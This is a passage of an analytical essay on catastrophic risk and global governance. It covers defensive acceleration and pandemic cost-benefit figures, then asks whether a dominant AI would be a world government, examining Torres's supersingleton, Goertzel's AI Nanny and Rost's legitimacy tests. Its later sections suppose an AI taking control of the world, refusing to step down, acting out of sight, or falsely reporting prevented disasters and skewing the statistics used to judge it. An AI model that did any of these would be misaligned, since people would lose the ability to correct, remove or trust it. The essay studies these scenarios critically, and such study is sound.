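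Choosing what to develop should therefore matter more than developing everything faster. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this case in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) develops the idea, which he calls defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that are better at protecting than at destroying, and to prefer those that do not give more power to a central authority.

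He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility could make are due within weeks. Most people do nothing at first, because filters and ventilation already clean indoor air. Later, about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak is over in two months. People share data from their devices using cryptography that hides who they are, and nobody needs to watch what anyone does in a laboratory or at home.

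Whether 60 per cent would be enough depends on how contagious the virus is. If each person who follows the advice causes 90 per cent fewer infections, the advice reduces transmission by 54 per cent. Air cleaning must then prevent enough of the remaining transmission to stop the outbreak from growing. If each infected person would infect three others without either measure, air cleaning must prevent about 28 per cent of the remaining transmission. If each would infect six, it must prevent 64 per cent. For a virus as contagious as measles, which spreads to 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, the figure is between 82 and 88 per cent. The remaining transmission includes infections in homes and on buses, so filters in offices and schools would not be enough.

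Vaccines in particular may come too late. If cases double every four days, one case becomes 33 million after 25 doublings, or a hundred days. Even a very fast vaccine programme therefore depends on something else to slow the disease first. Filters and masks can do this even against new pathogens, but people must install or stockpile them before the attack.

Some dangers may also have no effective defence. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen agrees with the critics that how dangerous something is depends on its surroundings. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have. But in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he warns of "dominant recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods of mass destruction that remain extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have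 invented. One example would be a cheap way to create a large black hole on Earth, which he finds implausible. He takes self-replicating nanomachines more seriously. The only protection against such a method might be to suppress the research that leads to it.

Good defences make it less likely that there is a "black ball" to be discovered, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. But the argument from defence does not refute the vulnerable world hypothesis, because a pathogen that masks and filters would contain was never a black ball.

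Buterin himself makes an exception for AI. The criticism he found most compelling was that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build defences. He would first make people legally liable for harm their AI systems cause. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI hardware would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed an authorization each week. This power would be much narrower than a world government's, but it would still be above individual states.

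### What national self-interest would pay for

Governments may not need a higher authority to make them spend more on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more even if it counts only benefits to Americans. They reject basing public policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because most voters do not care enough about those people to accept the sacrifices such a policy could demand.

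They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, they use Toby Ord's estimates of a 10 per cent risk of an AI disaster, a 3 per cent risk of an engineered pandemic and a 5 per cent risk of a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if it stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

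Shulman and Thornley propose measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most threatening virus families, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, safer laboratories, AI safety research, and taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert. Shulman and Thornley assume that together these measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

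Shulman and Thornley price this benefit using the value of a statistical life, which US agencies derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if all the costs came at the start and all the benefits at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

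| Fall in risk over the decade | Value of a statistical life | Yearly discount | Benefit to Americans | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $7 million | 7% | $65 billion | 0.16 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate. They use it to claim a ratio of "over 5", which is more cautious than the 8 their method gives. The first row of the table, which is not theirs, shows that the case fails if the measures work only a tenth as well as their cautious assumption. The case breaks even at about 0.06 points.

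How plausible a cut of 0.1 percentage points is depends on the size of the original risk. If the risk is 1.85 per cent per decade, the cut removes about a twentieth of it, which sounds achievable. But if Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the same cut would remove more than half. Shulman and Thornley offer no detailed evidence for the size of the reduction. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

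Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it does not require a guess about unprecedented disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. If such a pandemic happens about once a century, the annual risk is 1 per cent, and cutting it by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

Defenders of a global authority can accept all of this and still object that it ignores states that do not act. The benefit to a country grows with its population and wealth, so smaller and poorer countries have much less reason to pay. If a country of 10 million people valued lives as highly as the United States does, the cut worth $646 billion to Americans would be worth only about $20 billion to it. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share costs. On their cautious assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered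 the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. Rich countries could also pay for monitoring abroad. But Shulman and Thornley list paying other countries large fees for access to their water supplies among the costly measures that voters would be unlikely to accept.

The evidence that governments underspend also makes it harder to rely on their self-interest. If the United States has neglected measures that would benefit its own voters, other countries may neglect them too. But a world government could make the same mistake, so the evidence is a reason to improve decisions at every level and does not by itself favour a global authority.

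### Doubts about the danger

Other critics question whether mass destruction is becoming easier. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that many people in the technology world believe small groups can do more and more harm with guns, germs, computers and other means, but says he had not yet seen a data series that showed this. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors do and did not find one. Sandberg noted that weapons have become far more lethal, but that the most powerful also need large support teams.

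Hanson adds that lawyers warn against making law from extreme cases, and he fears the same mistake here. Unlikely disasters can be used to argue for more government or for less, and nobody has a good way to weigh these arguments against each other. He would rather improve how institutions govern, so that people could get more of government's benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

The missing trend is good evidence against a steady increase in danger, but weak evidence against a sudden one. If a certain kind of attack had not happened in fifty years, we could rule out only an annual chance above about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At 6 per cent a year, the chance of at least one attack in the next decade would still be 46 per cent. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, who said as an expert in explosives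 that the atomic bomb would never go off. All his experience was with weapons that worked differently.

Nielsen's "friendly world hypothesis" is that humanity is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its own destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He believed this for most of his life but has come to doubt it. He now thinks people's views on it depend largely on their training, because physicists and chemists have seen nature produce enormous effects from simple rules, while economists have less sense of how much remains undiscovered. That may explain part of the disagreement, but it does not show which side is right.

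David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that collapse could also come from a certain kind of complexity that makes societies fragile, so that failures in several systems could combine into a catastrophe. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Manheim treats this as a special case of Bostrom's vulnerable world, so it is not a reason for optimism.

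The case for surveillance as a general remedy is weaker if catastrophes can come from fragile systems as well as from malicious people. Surveillance can help police stop someone who plans to release a virus, but it doesn't reduce dependence on the same few suppliers. Spare capacity, local stocks and backup systems would help more, and national governments and companies can provide many of them. A single worldwide monitoring system might add to the fragility if other institutions came to depend on it. A defender of global governance could answer that no single government is responsible for a chain of failures that crosses borders, so someone has to look after the whole system. That would justify an international body that coordinates preparations, though not necessarily one that can command states.

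In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković offers two additions to Bostrom's proposals. The first is to map possible technologies before anyone develops them, so that people know which lines of research to avoid. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who cannot recall every part of an engine but knows what each group of parts does and where it tends to fail. He objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor treats invention as a matter of luck, although researchers and funders choose what to work on.

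A good map would allow narrow controls instead of universal surveillance, but it could also help attackers. Nielsen recalls that a physicist worked out a design for a crude nuclear bomb after reading an interview in which a weapons designer hinted that a simple one existed. The map's makers would have to keep parts of it secret, so somebody must decide who may see it.

Ćirković also proposes finding out what turns people into members of the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization whatever the consequences for themselves. He suspects that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of them. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, harsh surveillance could create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch.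 But a novel is weak evidence, and the doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. Bostrom also estimates that even halving the group would do little to reduce the risk.

### Many authorities instead of one

Several bodies can each control something an attacker needs. A national regulator can license and inspect laboratories. A company that makes DNA to order can check the requested sequence against known pathogens and verify the customer's identity. Universities and professional bodies can refuse to approve a project or discipline a member who breaks the rules, and funders can withhold money. None of them has to watch the whole population, because they deal only with people who seek particular materials, skills or permissions.

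Even mediocre checks can be effective together if an attacker has to get past all of them. Four independent checks that each miss one attempt in five would let through only 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, of attempts. But checks are less effective if the attacker has to get past only one and can choose which. If ten companies sell the same material and each has a 95 per cent chance of screening its customers properly, the chance that at least one does not is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and it rises with each additional supplier.

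National governments can close some of these gaps by requiring every supplier on their territory to screen customers. Those with large markets can also extend their rules abroad by barring trade with foreign companies that do not screen. This works for materials that few companies can make, but much less well once people can make the material themselves or when a government protects a supplier that breaks the rules.

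Companies will not always supply safety without pressure. Nielsen argues that markets respond much better to dangers that are obvious to customers than to harm that is slow, hard to measure or borne by other people. When three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Refrigerator makers, by contrast, replaced ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, with chemicals that were safe in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually agreed to phase out these chemicals, and Nielsen thinks it helped that Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from the change.

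An engineered pandemic is closer to the ozone case, because most of its victims would have had no dealings with the company whose product made it possible. Taxes and liability can give companies a reason to avoid harming such people. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give computer and biology facilities everywhere a reason to improve their security. But liability works only if someone survives to sue and the defendant can pay, so it is a poor deterrent to risks of global catastrophe.

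Dividing decisions among several authorities also limits the damage from one bad decision. Buterin argues that central authorities are often themselves the source of risk. He says the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air, and he thinks government-funded research may have started the pandemic, though its origin remains in dispute. Because the organization could not dictate policy, other authorities were free to act sooner, and by March 2020 Japan's government was warning people to avoid poorly ventilated rooms. A world authority with the same mistaken view could have suppressed such advice everywhere.

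A government that has the power to solve a problem may also choose not to. Many states subsidize fossil fuels or farming practices that cause well-known harm, because a small group gains a lot and everyone else loses a little. Critics of Bostrom expect these pressures to continue under a world government, which could spread the cost of a subsidy over billions of taxpayers.

However, giving several bodies a veto prevents one careless body from approving a dangerous experiment, but it also lets one overcautious body block a useful vaccine. Requiring approval from only one body solves the second problem but creates the first. Separate national governments mostly work this way, since a project that one country forbids can often move to another. This is an advantage for medicines but a serious weakness for research that could endanger the whole world.

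If surveillance did become necessary, Nielsen thinks people could divide the work among organizations with different motives. He says surveillance agencies have rarely done this and have usually faced little outside oversight or competition, so there are many obvious improvements to try. He notes that Apple knows more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done individuals relatively little harm. Part of the reason may be that Apple cannot imprison anyone. Someone would still need that power to stop an attack, and Nielsen does not yet have a design for using it safely.

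Defenders of a global authority can also argue that governments themselves are a source of risk. Buterin expects any national law on AI safety to exempt the country's own armed forces. The same problem arises with biological weapons, where states have run the largest programmes. Overlapping civilian bodies can obstruct a cult or a lone scientist, but they have little power over a military laboratory whose government wants it to continue.

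### What would show that defence beats attack in biology

Even if deaths from natural epidemics fell for decades, that would not settle whether the defences could stop a deliberate attack, because natural viruses are not designed to evade them. Testing the defences against people who are trying to get past them would provide better evidence.

One useful test would measure how soon monitoring can detect an unfamiliar pathogen. Organizers could add harmless genetic material to wastewater without telling the monitoring teams what to look for or where. They could then estimate how many people a real virus would have infected before the teams raised the alarm. If cases double every four days, noticing an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 10,000 gains almost four weeks. The teams would have to detect unknown sequences in poor countries as well as rich ones.

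Large trials could show how far clean air reduces infection. Researchers would need to clean the air in homes and public transport as well as schools and offices in some towns, then compare infections with those in similar towns. Reductions of 30 per cent would be valuable, but masks and clean air would need to reduce infections by much more against a virus as contagious as measles. Unannounced exercises would also need to show that stockpiles reach people quickly and that enough people use them.

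The hardest thing to measure is how the balance between attack and defence changes when attackers adapt. One team of experts, working under strict security, could search on paper for weaknesses in the defences while another team tried to close them. Defence would be winning if closing a weakness regularly took less time and money than finding and exploiting it, even with AI systems helping both sides. If the experts kept finding cheap methods of attack that nobody could counter before they caused mass deaths, the case for stopping attackers in advance would become much stronger.

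## The claim that a dominant AI would be a world government

The critics in the previous section were arguing about an authority that people would set up deliberately. An AI could also acquire the powers of a world government without a treaty or a founding assembly. The reasoning behind this claim comes down to a short argument:

1. Anything that can make rules for everyone, enforce them and stop rivals from displacing it does the work of a world government.
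2. An AI in control of the world could do all of this.
3. Such an AI would therefore be a world government in function.

The second step is hard to reject, because being able to do these things is most of what "in control of the world" means, whether or not an AI ever gets that far. The first step is more open to dispute because it assumes that whoever does the work of a government is the government. People often use the word this way. A warlord who taxes a valley and punishes its thieves is its government for practical purposes, even if the residents never consented to his rule. But the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. A dominant AI might not meet that definition, because it might never make such a claim or nobody might believe it.

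Being able to make rules is also different from making them. An AI that could overrule every state but never did would have a government's power but would not be governing anyone.

### Who would be ruling

How well the argument works depends on whose goals the AI pursues. The first case is an AI that pursues its own. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that an agent with a decisive advantage can make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant and typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself.

 

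Such an AI would govern people only if it wanted something from them. If it needed their labour, or needed them not to interfere, it might issue orders and punish disobedience, as human conquerors have done. If it was indifferent to them, it might cover farmland with computers without ever giving an order, and people would experience it more as a natural disaster than as a ruler. In the worst outcome, human extinction, it would have nobody to govern, so the claim that a dominant AI would be a world government would be false. It could still be a singleton, because Bostrom's definition requires supremacy and effective control over a domain, and an AI alone on Earth would control all the territory.

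An AI might instead obey a person or group. That person or group would then be the government, and the AI would serve as its army, police and civil service. If the AI obeyed an elected world assembly, the result would be a democratic world government. If it obeyed a dictator, he would no longer need officials and soldiers who might refuse his orders. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* treats a superintelligence run by a government as much more hazardous than one run by a company, because governments write their own laws and even the best have tortured people when they thought their survival was at stake. The essay imagines Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state, with "a superintelligent brain". A ruler could also become a figurehead by approving everything the AI recommended without being able to judge it.

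Finally, an AI might enforce only a few background rules. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, micromanagement and a tendency to expand their powers. He suggests that it might even make society more diverse, if that helped it achieve its goals. States could keep their parliaments, taxes and courts, and most people might hardly notice the AI in daily life.

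But enforcing even a short list of rules can require wide powers. To enforce a ban on pandemic pathogens, the AI would have to monitor laboratories and decide which vaccine research was too dangerous. To prevent rival AIs, it would have to monitor large computers everywhere. If it did this out of sight, a researcher whose equipment stopped working could not tell enforcement from a fault, and she could not appeal. Bostrom's enforcer could avoid this by publishing its rules and explaining its interventions, but people would then be more aware of it.

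The claim that a dominant AI would be a world government applies to an AI that has already won. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, warns military readers that an AI singleton could end war or set off a catastrophic one between those who have a singleton and those trying to build one. He uses "singleton" for an AI that takes over central decision-making for an organization or a society, which might be a single country. In Bostrom's sense, neither side in such a war would have a singleton yet. Bostrom notes that creating a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous, and that trying to prevent one could sometimes be too.

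### Torres's supersingleton

Some writers have wanted an AI to take on this role. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argued that the only plausible way to keep order in a world of heavily armed small groups was a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence. The philosopher Émile P. Torres published the chapter under the name Phil Torres and discussed it in a podcast interview, *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019). The argument has roughly these steps:

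1. A few people would destroy humanity if they could. Torres calls them omnicidal agents.
2. Dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and destructive uses, are giving people outside government unprecedented power to attack.
3. The world will not simply stop developing these technologies.
4. Some scholars therefore want states to become a little "less liberal" and monitor their citizens on a large scale.
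5. But the spread of offensive power is also weakening the ability of states to enforce the law, so they may be unable to do this policing.
6. An authority that small groups cannot weaken would have to do it, and a friendly superintelligence is the only plausible candidate at present.
7. Researchers should therefore give priority to the control problem, which is how to ensure that an AI more intelligent than humans benefits them.

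The first four steps resemble the case for preventive policing that Bostrom made at about the same time. But Torres thinks the technology is undermining the police themselves, which would make stronger national surveillance an unreliable way to keep people safe.

The argument depends mostly on that fifth step, which is doubtful as a general trend. The interview's reading list includes the 2016 attack on the internet company Dyn, in which attackers used hijacked household devices to make major websites unreachable for hours. A small group caused widespread disruption, but one participant later pleaded guilty in an American court, so the state could still enforce its laws. Cameras, DNA analysis and AI also help the police, and nobody has shown that attackers gain more from new technology than governments do. An omnicidal attacker would not fear arrest, which is a reason to stop attacks in advance,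 but it does not show that states have become too weak to do so.

Torres also has to rule out alternatives to the supersingleton. If clean air, vaccines and checks on suppliers could contain most attacks, states would not need to watch everyone and the supersingleton would not be the only solution. States would also have to keep order and protect the laboratory building a friendly superintelligence until it was finished. The weaker the states are, the less likely they are to succeed.

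The supersingleton would rest on what Torres calls a "post-singularity social contract". A social contract is an agreement, real or imagined, in which people accept an authority in return for its protection. The last step of the argument, that the control problem deserves priority, does not depend on anyone accepting such a contract. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not anyone had asked it to govern, so even a person who hated the idea of AI rule could agree with that step.

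Torres has probably abandoned the supersingleton proposal, since someone who campaigns against building AGI is unlikely to want a more powerful AI to run the world. Torres's curriculum vitae still lists the chapter, but later entries include a 2021 article called "Against Longtermism", a 2024 lecture on the "reckless race" to build AGI, and a 2024 conference on resisting the rush to build it. The argument for the proposal starts from the framework of agential risk, the study of people who might cause a catastrophe, which a 2023 paper reassesses, judging by its title. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru traced that race to seven interlocking ideologies. Torres does not seem to have explicitly retracted the proposal.

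### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a temporary ruler, an "AI Nanny", to give humanity time to prepare for the Singularity. This is a predicted point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee the result. His case has five premises. Nobody can practically halt technological progress. Progress lets people do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters. An AI Nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to launch a good Singularity. Finally, permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable. Goertzel calls only the last a value judgement and considers the others likely but not certain.

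The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people. He puts the difference at roughly that between humans and apes, which is hardly small. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, both online and in the physical world, and would control a huge number of robots. It would also have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings. Its programmers would give it goals and restrictions, including these:

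- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods such as food, water and housing.
- It must prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It should listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.
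- It should not change its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence.

When critics objected that this would require a world government, Goertzel agreed that it would, "sort of". Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more than they do today. His answer is about how the Nanny would come to power, but by either route it would then function as a world government. It would be a fairly ambitious one, because ending shortages of food and housing would take far more than enforcing a few background rules.

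The protection for public opinion is weaker than it looks. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, so the Nanny could take an action that every Indian opposed as long as most other people did not mind. Nobody would vote on its plans. The Nanny would have to predict what people would think of a plan if they knew about it, and the public would have no independent way to correct a wrong prediction before it acted.

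The time limit is also less reassuring than the nanny metaphor suggests. A nanny leaves once the children grow up, but Goertzel's Nanny would hand the world to another AI, and its listed goals do not include returning control to people. He calls the 200-year limit somewhat arbitrary. If humanity still did not know how to launch a good Singularity by then, he suggests restarting the Nanny for another couple of centuries. Humanity would have to wait out the full term even if it learned how after 20 years. A later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a design that would delay the Singularity "eternally", which is difficult to reconcile with his objection to permanent limits.

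Goertzel also responds to many other objections. He denies that power would corrupt the Nanny, because he thinks power's corrupting effect is part of human psychology, which an AI has no reason to share. He answers only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after launch. Another objection is that the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He replies that other people who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password. This is a poor deterrent, because developers who had left out the password could not easily prove its absence and would run the same risk, while those who had included it would have the Nanny to protect them. His suggestion that an open, international and democratic community should build the Nanny is more promising.

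He doesn't pretend to like the idea. He calls it odious, but says the same of government, which he thinks people need anyway.

### Power and the right to rule

An AI with these powers would meet a functional definition of government. Most philosophers of political authority require more than effective control, but they disagree about what else is needed. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests AI rule against several of their theories. The table adds Hobbes, whose view most favours the functional argument.

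| Philosopher | What gives a ruler authority | Could a dominant AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Hobbes | People submit to it in return for protection | Yes, for as long as it protected them |
| John Rawls | It acts under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, for reasons they can follow | Not if its reasoning is beyond them |
| Jürgen Habermas | Its laws come from discussion among free and equal citizens | Not if it makes the laws itself |
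| Joseph Raz | Following it helps people do what they already have reason to do | Perhaps, if they can check its record |
| Philip Pettit | The people share control over it, so it cannot interfere with them arbitrarily | Not if they cannot effectively challenge it |
| Evan Fox-Decent | It acts for the people as a trustee would | Only if they could end the arrangement |

Pettit's view matters most for an AI that enforces only a few rules. He defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, an AI that could overrule everyone would dominate them even if it never used its power. People who think freedom only means being left alone could be much happier under the same AI.

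Rost argues that all the modern theories assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of the rulers and the ruled. To see what happens without it, he imagines an AI with much less power than Goertzel's Nanny, working in a single field such as monitoring existential risks. States would keep all their other powers, people could suspend or dissolve the AI, and its mandate would need regular renewal. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He still finds structural failures on four of six tests, and a dominant AI without those limits would do no better. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, the tendency of the AI's powers to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, legitimacy and domination, would need new political theory.

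He explains part of the problem by comparing the AI with a central bank. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors and replace them. If one check is weak, the others can make up for it. But each check works only if the legislators can judge the bank's performance. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to interpret its reasons, judge its answers or enforce a penalty, and all the checks could fail together.

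One objection is that Rost guarantees his result by holding a superhuman mind to standards designed for humans. He replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and computer-generated risk scores in criminal sentencing doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superhuman AI could pass them. Someone who thinks such an AI might deserve to rule can answer that the standards need revising. Rost partly agrees, since he says theorists may need a basis for legitimacy other than reasons that everyone can follow.

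### Whether good results or consent could justify AI rule

Rost considers good results the best argument for AI rule. If governments are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes, a ruler that produced much better outcomes would seem to have a good claim to legitimacy. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by experts partly because no group of people had ever shown the necessary knowledge and virtue, but a superintelligence might at least have the knowledge.

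David Estlund replies that expertise does not make anyone the boss. A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to decide for him. Critics might say that diet is a private matter, while someone who builds a pathogen endangers everyone. That is a reason for somebody to have the power to stop him, but it does not settle who should have it.

People would also need to know that the results were good. Some results are easy to judge, and Rost seems too pessimistic about these. A parent can see that fewer children are dying without understanding how the AI designed a vaccine. Prevented disasters are harder to judge. If the AI reported that it had stopped three pandemics in a year when none happened, people could not easily tell whether it had saved them or there had been no attackers. With many governments, they could compare one country with another, but a single world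 authority would leave no country outside its control for comparison. The AI might also influence the statistics people used to judge it.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools might solve the first problem. He expects the second to remain, because an AI restricted to reasoning that humans can follow would lose its advantage. It might keep some of that advantage by finding solutions that people could verify but would never have found, much as a sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. This would work better for making rules than for enforcing them. People could write and understand a ban on pandemic pathogens and still be unable to follow the AI's reasons for thinking that a particular biologist was about to break it.

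Consent at the start would answer a different complaint, that someone had imposed the AI on everyone else. A worldwide vote would also let people set conditions. The Roman republic gave dictators almost unlimited power in emergencies, for six months at most. In the usual story, Cincinnatus defeated the enemy in sixteen days in 458 BC and then resigned. Rost thinks such arrangements worked because the dictator was only somewhat more capable than the people around him and had reason to fear the consequences of staying in power. A superintelligent ruler might have nothing to fear from refusing to step down.

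People born after a founding vote would have had no say in it. Goertzel's 200 years would cover about eight generations, although the original voters might still be alive at the end if the Nanny had abolished involuntary death. Regular renewal votes would solve this in principle, but Rost warns that each vote could become a formality if people could no longer challenge the AI effectively. They might also vote away more of their power each time because the AI was doing so well, or let it exceed its mandate in a crisis and approve this afterwards. People could therefore end up with a ruler that nobody could remove, even if every step had been democratic.

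Consent would therefore have to include a real power to withdraw it. This is compatible with the functional argument, which requires a world government to be able to stop rivals from displacing it. A democratic state can defeat an armed rebellion, and its leaders still give up power when they lose an election. A dominant AI would likewise have to obey a vote to dismiss it, even though it could resist.

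AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with people who want to correct it or shut it down. According to Rost, an AI might be corrigible because it values accepting correction, or because its design makes resistance impossible however capable it is. Nobody knows how to guarantee either in a superintelligence. An AI might also be corrigible because it is too weak to resist, but the argument is not about weak AIs. Rost leaves open the possibility that a capable AI would choose to accept limits to keep human trust.

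### The circularity objection

The legitimacy of AI rule thus depends on solving alignment, which is still an open problem, and so does its value as protection against existential risk. A dominant AI would remove other dangers only if it was aligned, and building one would risk giving a misaligned AI control of the world. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to Goertzel's proposal on these grounds. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they suggested that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a "Friendly AI", an older term for an aligned superintelligence. People who had solved those problems would have less need of a Nanny to give them time.

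Goertzel thinks the Nanny would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI. He says the hardest part of building a Friendly AI is making sure it keeps its goals while it redesigns itself, and the Nanny would be forbidden to redesign itself radically. But the programmers would still have to state the goals correctly and make the Nanny follow them, and Goertzel admits that stating them precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution. His confidence also depended on his expectation that the first AGI would have explicit goals written down by its designers. He conceded that a system whose workings they barely understood might be harder to control. Today's leading models are closer to that kind of system, because they learn their behaviour from training and their developers can explain only some of it.

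Torres avoids the circularity in one respect, by concluding that researchers should solve the control problem first. The proposal therefore offers no protection until they succeed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the challenges that rapid AI progress will bring, but that others will arrive before it does.

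A rough calculation shows how reliable the AI would have to be. Let r be the chance of an existential catastrophe this century without a dominant AI, and let m be the chance that a dominant AI would itself cause one. If the AI removed every other risk, building it would improve humanity's chances only if m was smaller than r. Toby Ord's estimates put r at about 17 per cent, of which 10 percentage points come from AI. If nobody else was going to build a dangerous AI, m would have to be below about 7 per cent, the risk from other sources. If the dominant AI would also prevent other dangerous AIs, m would have to be below about 17 per cent. If half of the risk comes before the AI is ready, both limits roughly halve, to 3 and 9 per cent. The comparison covers only existential catastrophe, not the harm of living under a safe but unjust ruler.

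The limit is higher in the second case because someone else might build a superintelligence anyway, which is the main reply to the circularity objection. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, thinks humanity should not build such machines unless it can show that they are reliably stable and obedient. But the machines would give their makers immense power, and an arms race would make restraint difficult. He would welcome an indefinite delay, but thinks history gives little reason to count on one. If he is right, refusing to build a well-designed AI would leave superintelligence to less careful developers.

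Critics question how inevitable this is. In a review of 81 papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil report that it remains highly contested whether AI could escape human control at all. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the loudest warnings come from people building the technology, and that their predictions are a form of politics. A company's wish to build superintelligence is a reason to distrust its claim that "someone will build it anyway", though it doesn't make the claim false, since each developer who acts on that belief makes it more likely to come true. Governments could also try to prohibit superintelligence, as they have restricted some weapons and human genetic engineering.

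Even if a superintelligence is coming, nobody has to put it in charge. An aligned system could design vaccines, find weaknesses in computer networks and advise governments, while people kept the power to reject its advice. Goertzel could answer that this would not stop a careless group from building a misaligned rival. Governments might be able to prevent that by enforcing a ban with the aligned system's help. If that was not enough, they would be under pressure to let the system act without waiting for their permission.

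## The case that concentrated world power is itself an existential risk

A world authority could protect everyone from pandemics and rogue AIs and still cause an existential catastrophe by becoming a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would ruin humanity's future even if everyone survived.

### Why one bad regime could be worse than many

Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when a single state goes bad. Better-run rivals may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people can emigrate. Foreign technology and science may filter in, and more successful societies give reformers and revolutionaries a model to copy. Divided Germany had most of these protections. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many who stayed could watch West German television and see how their neighbours lived. Under a bad singleton,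 people would have no other state to observe or flee to.

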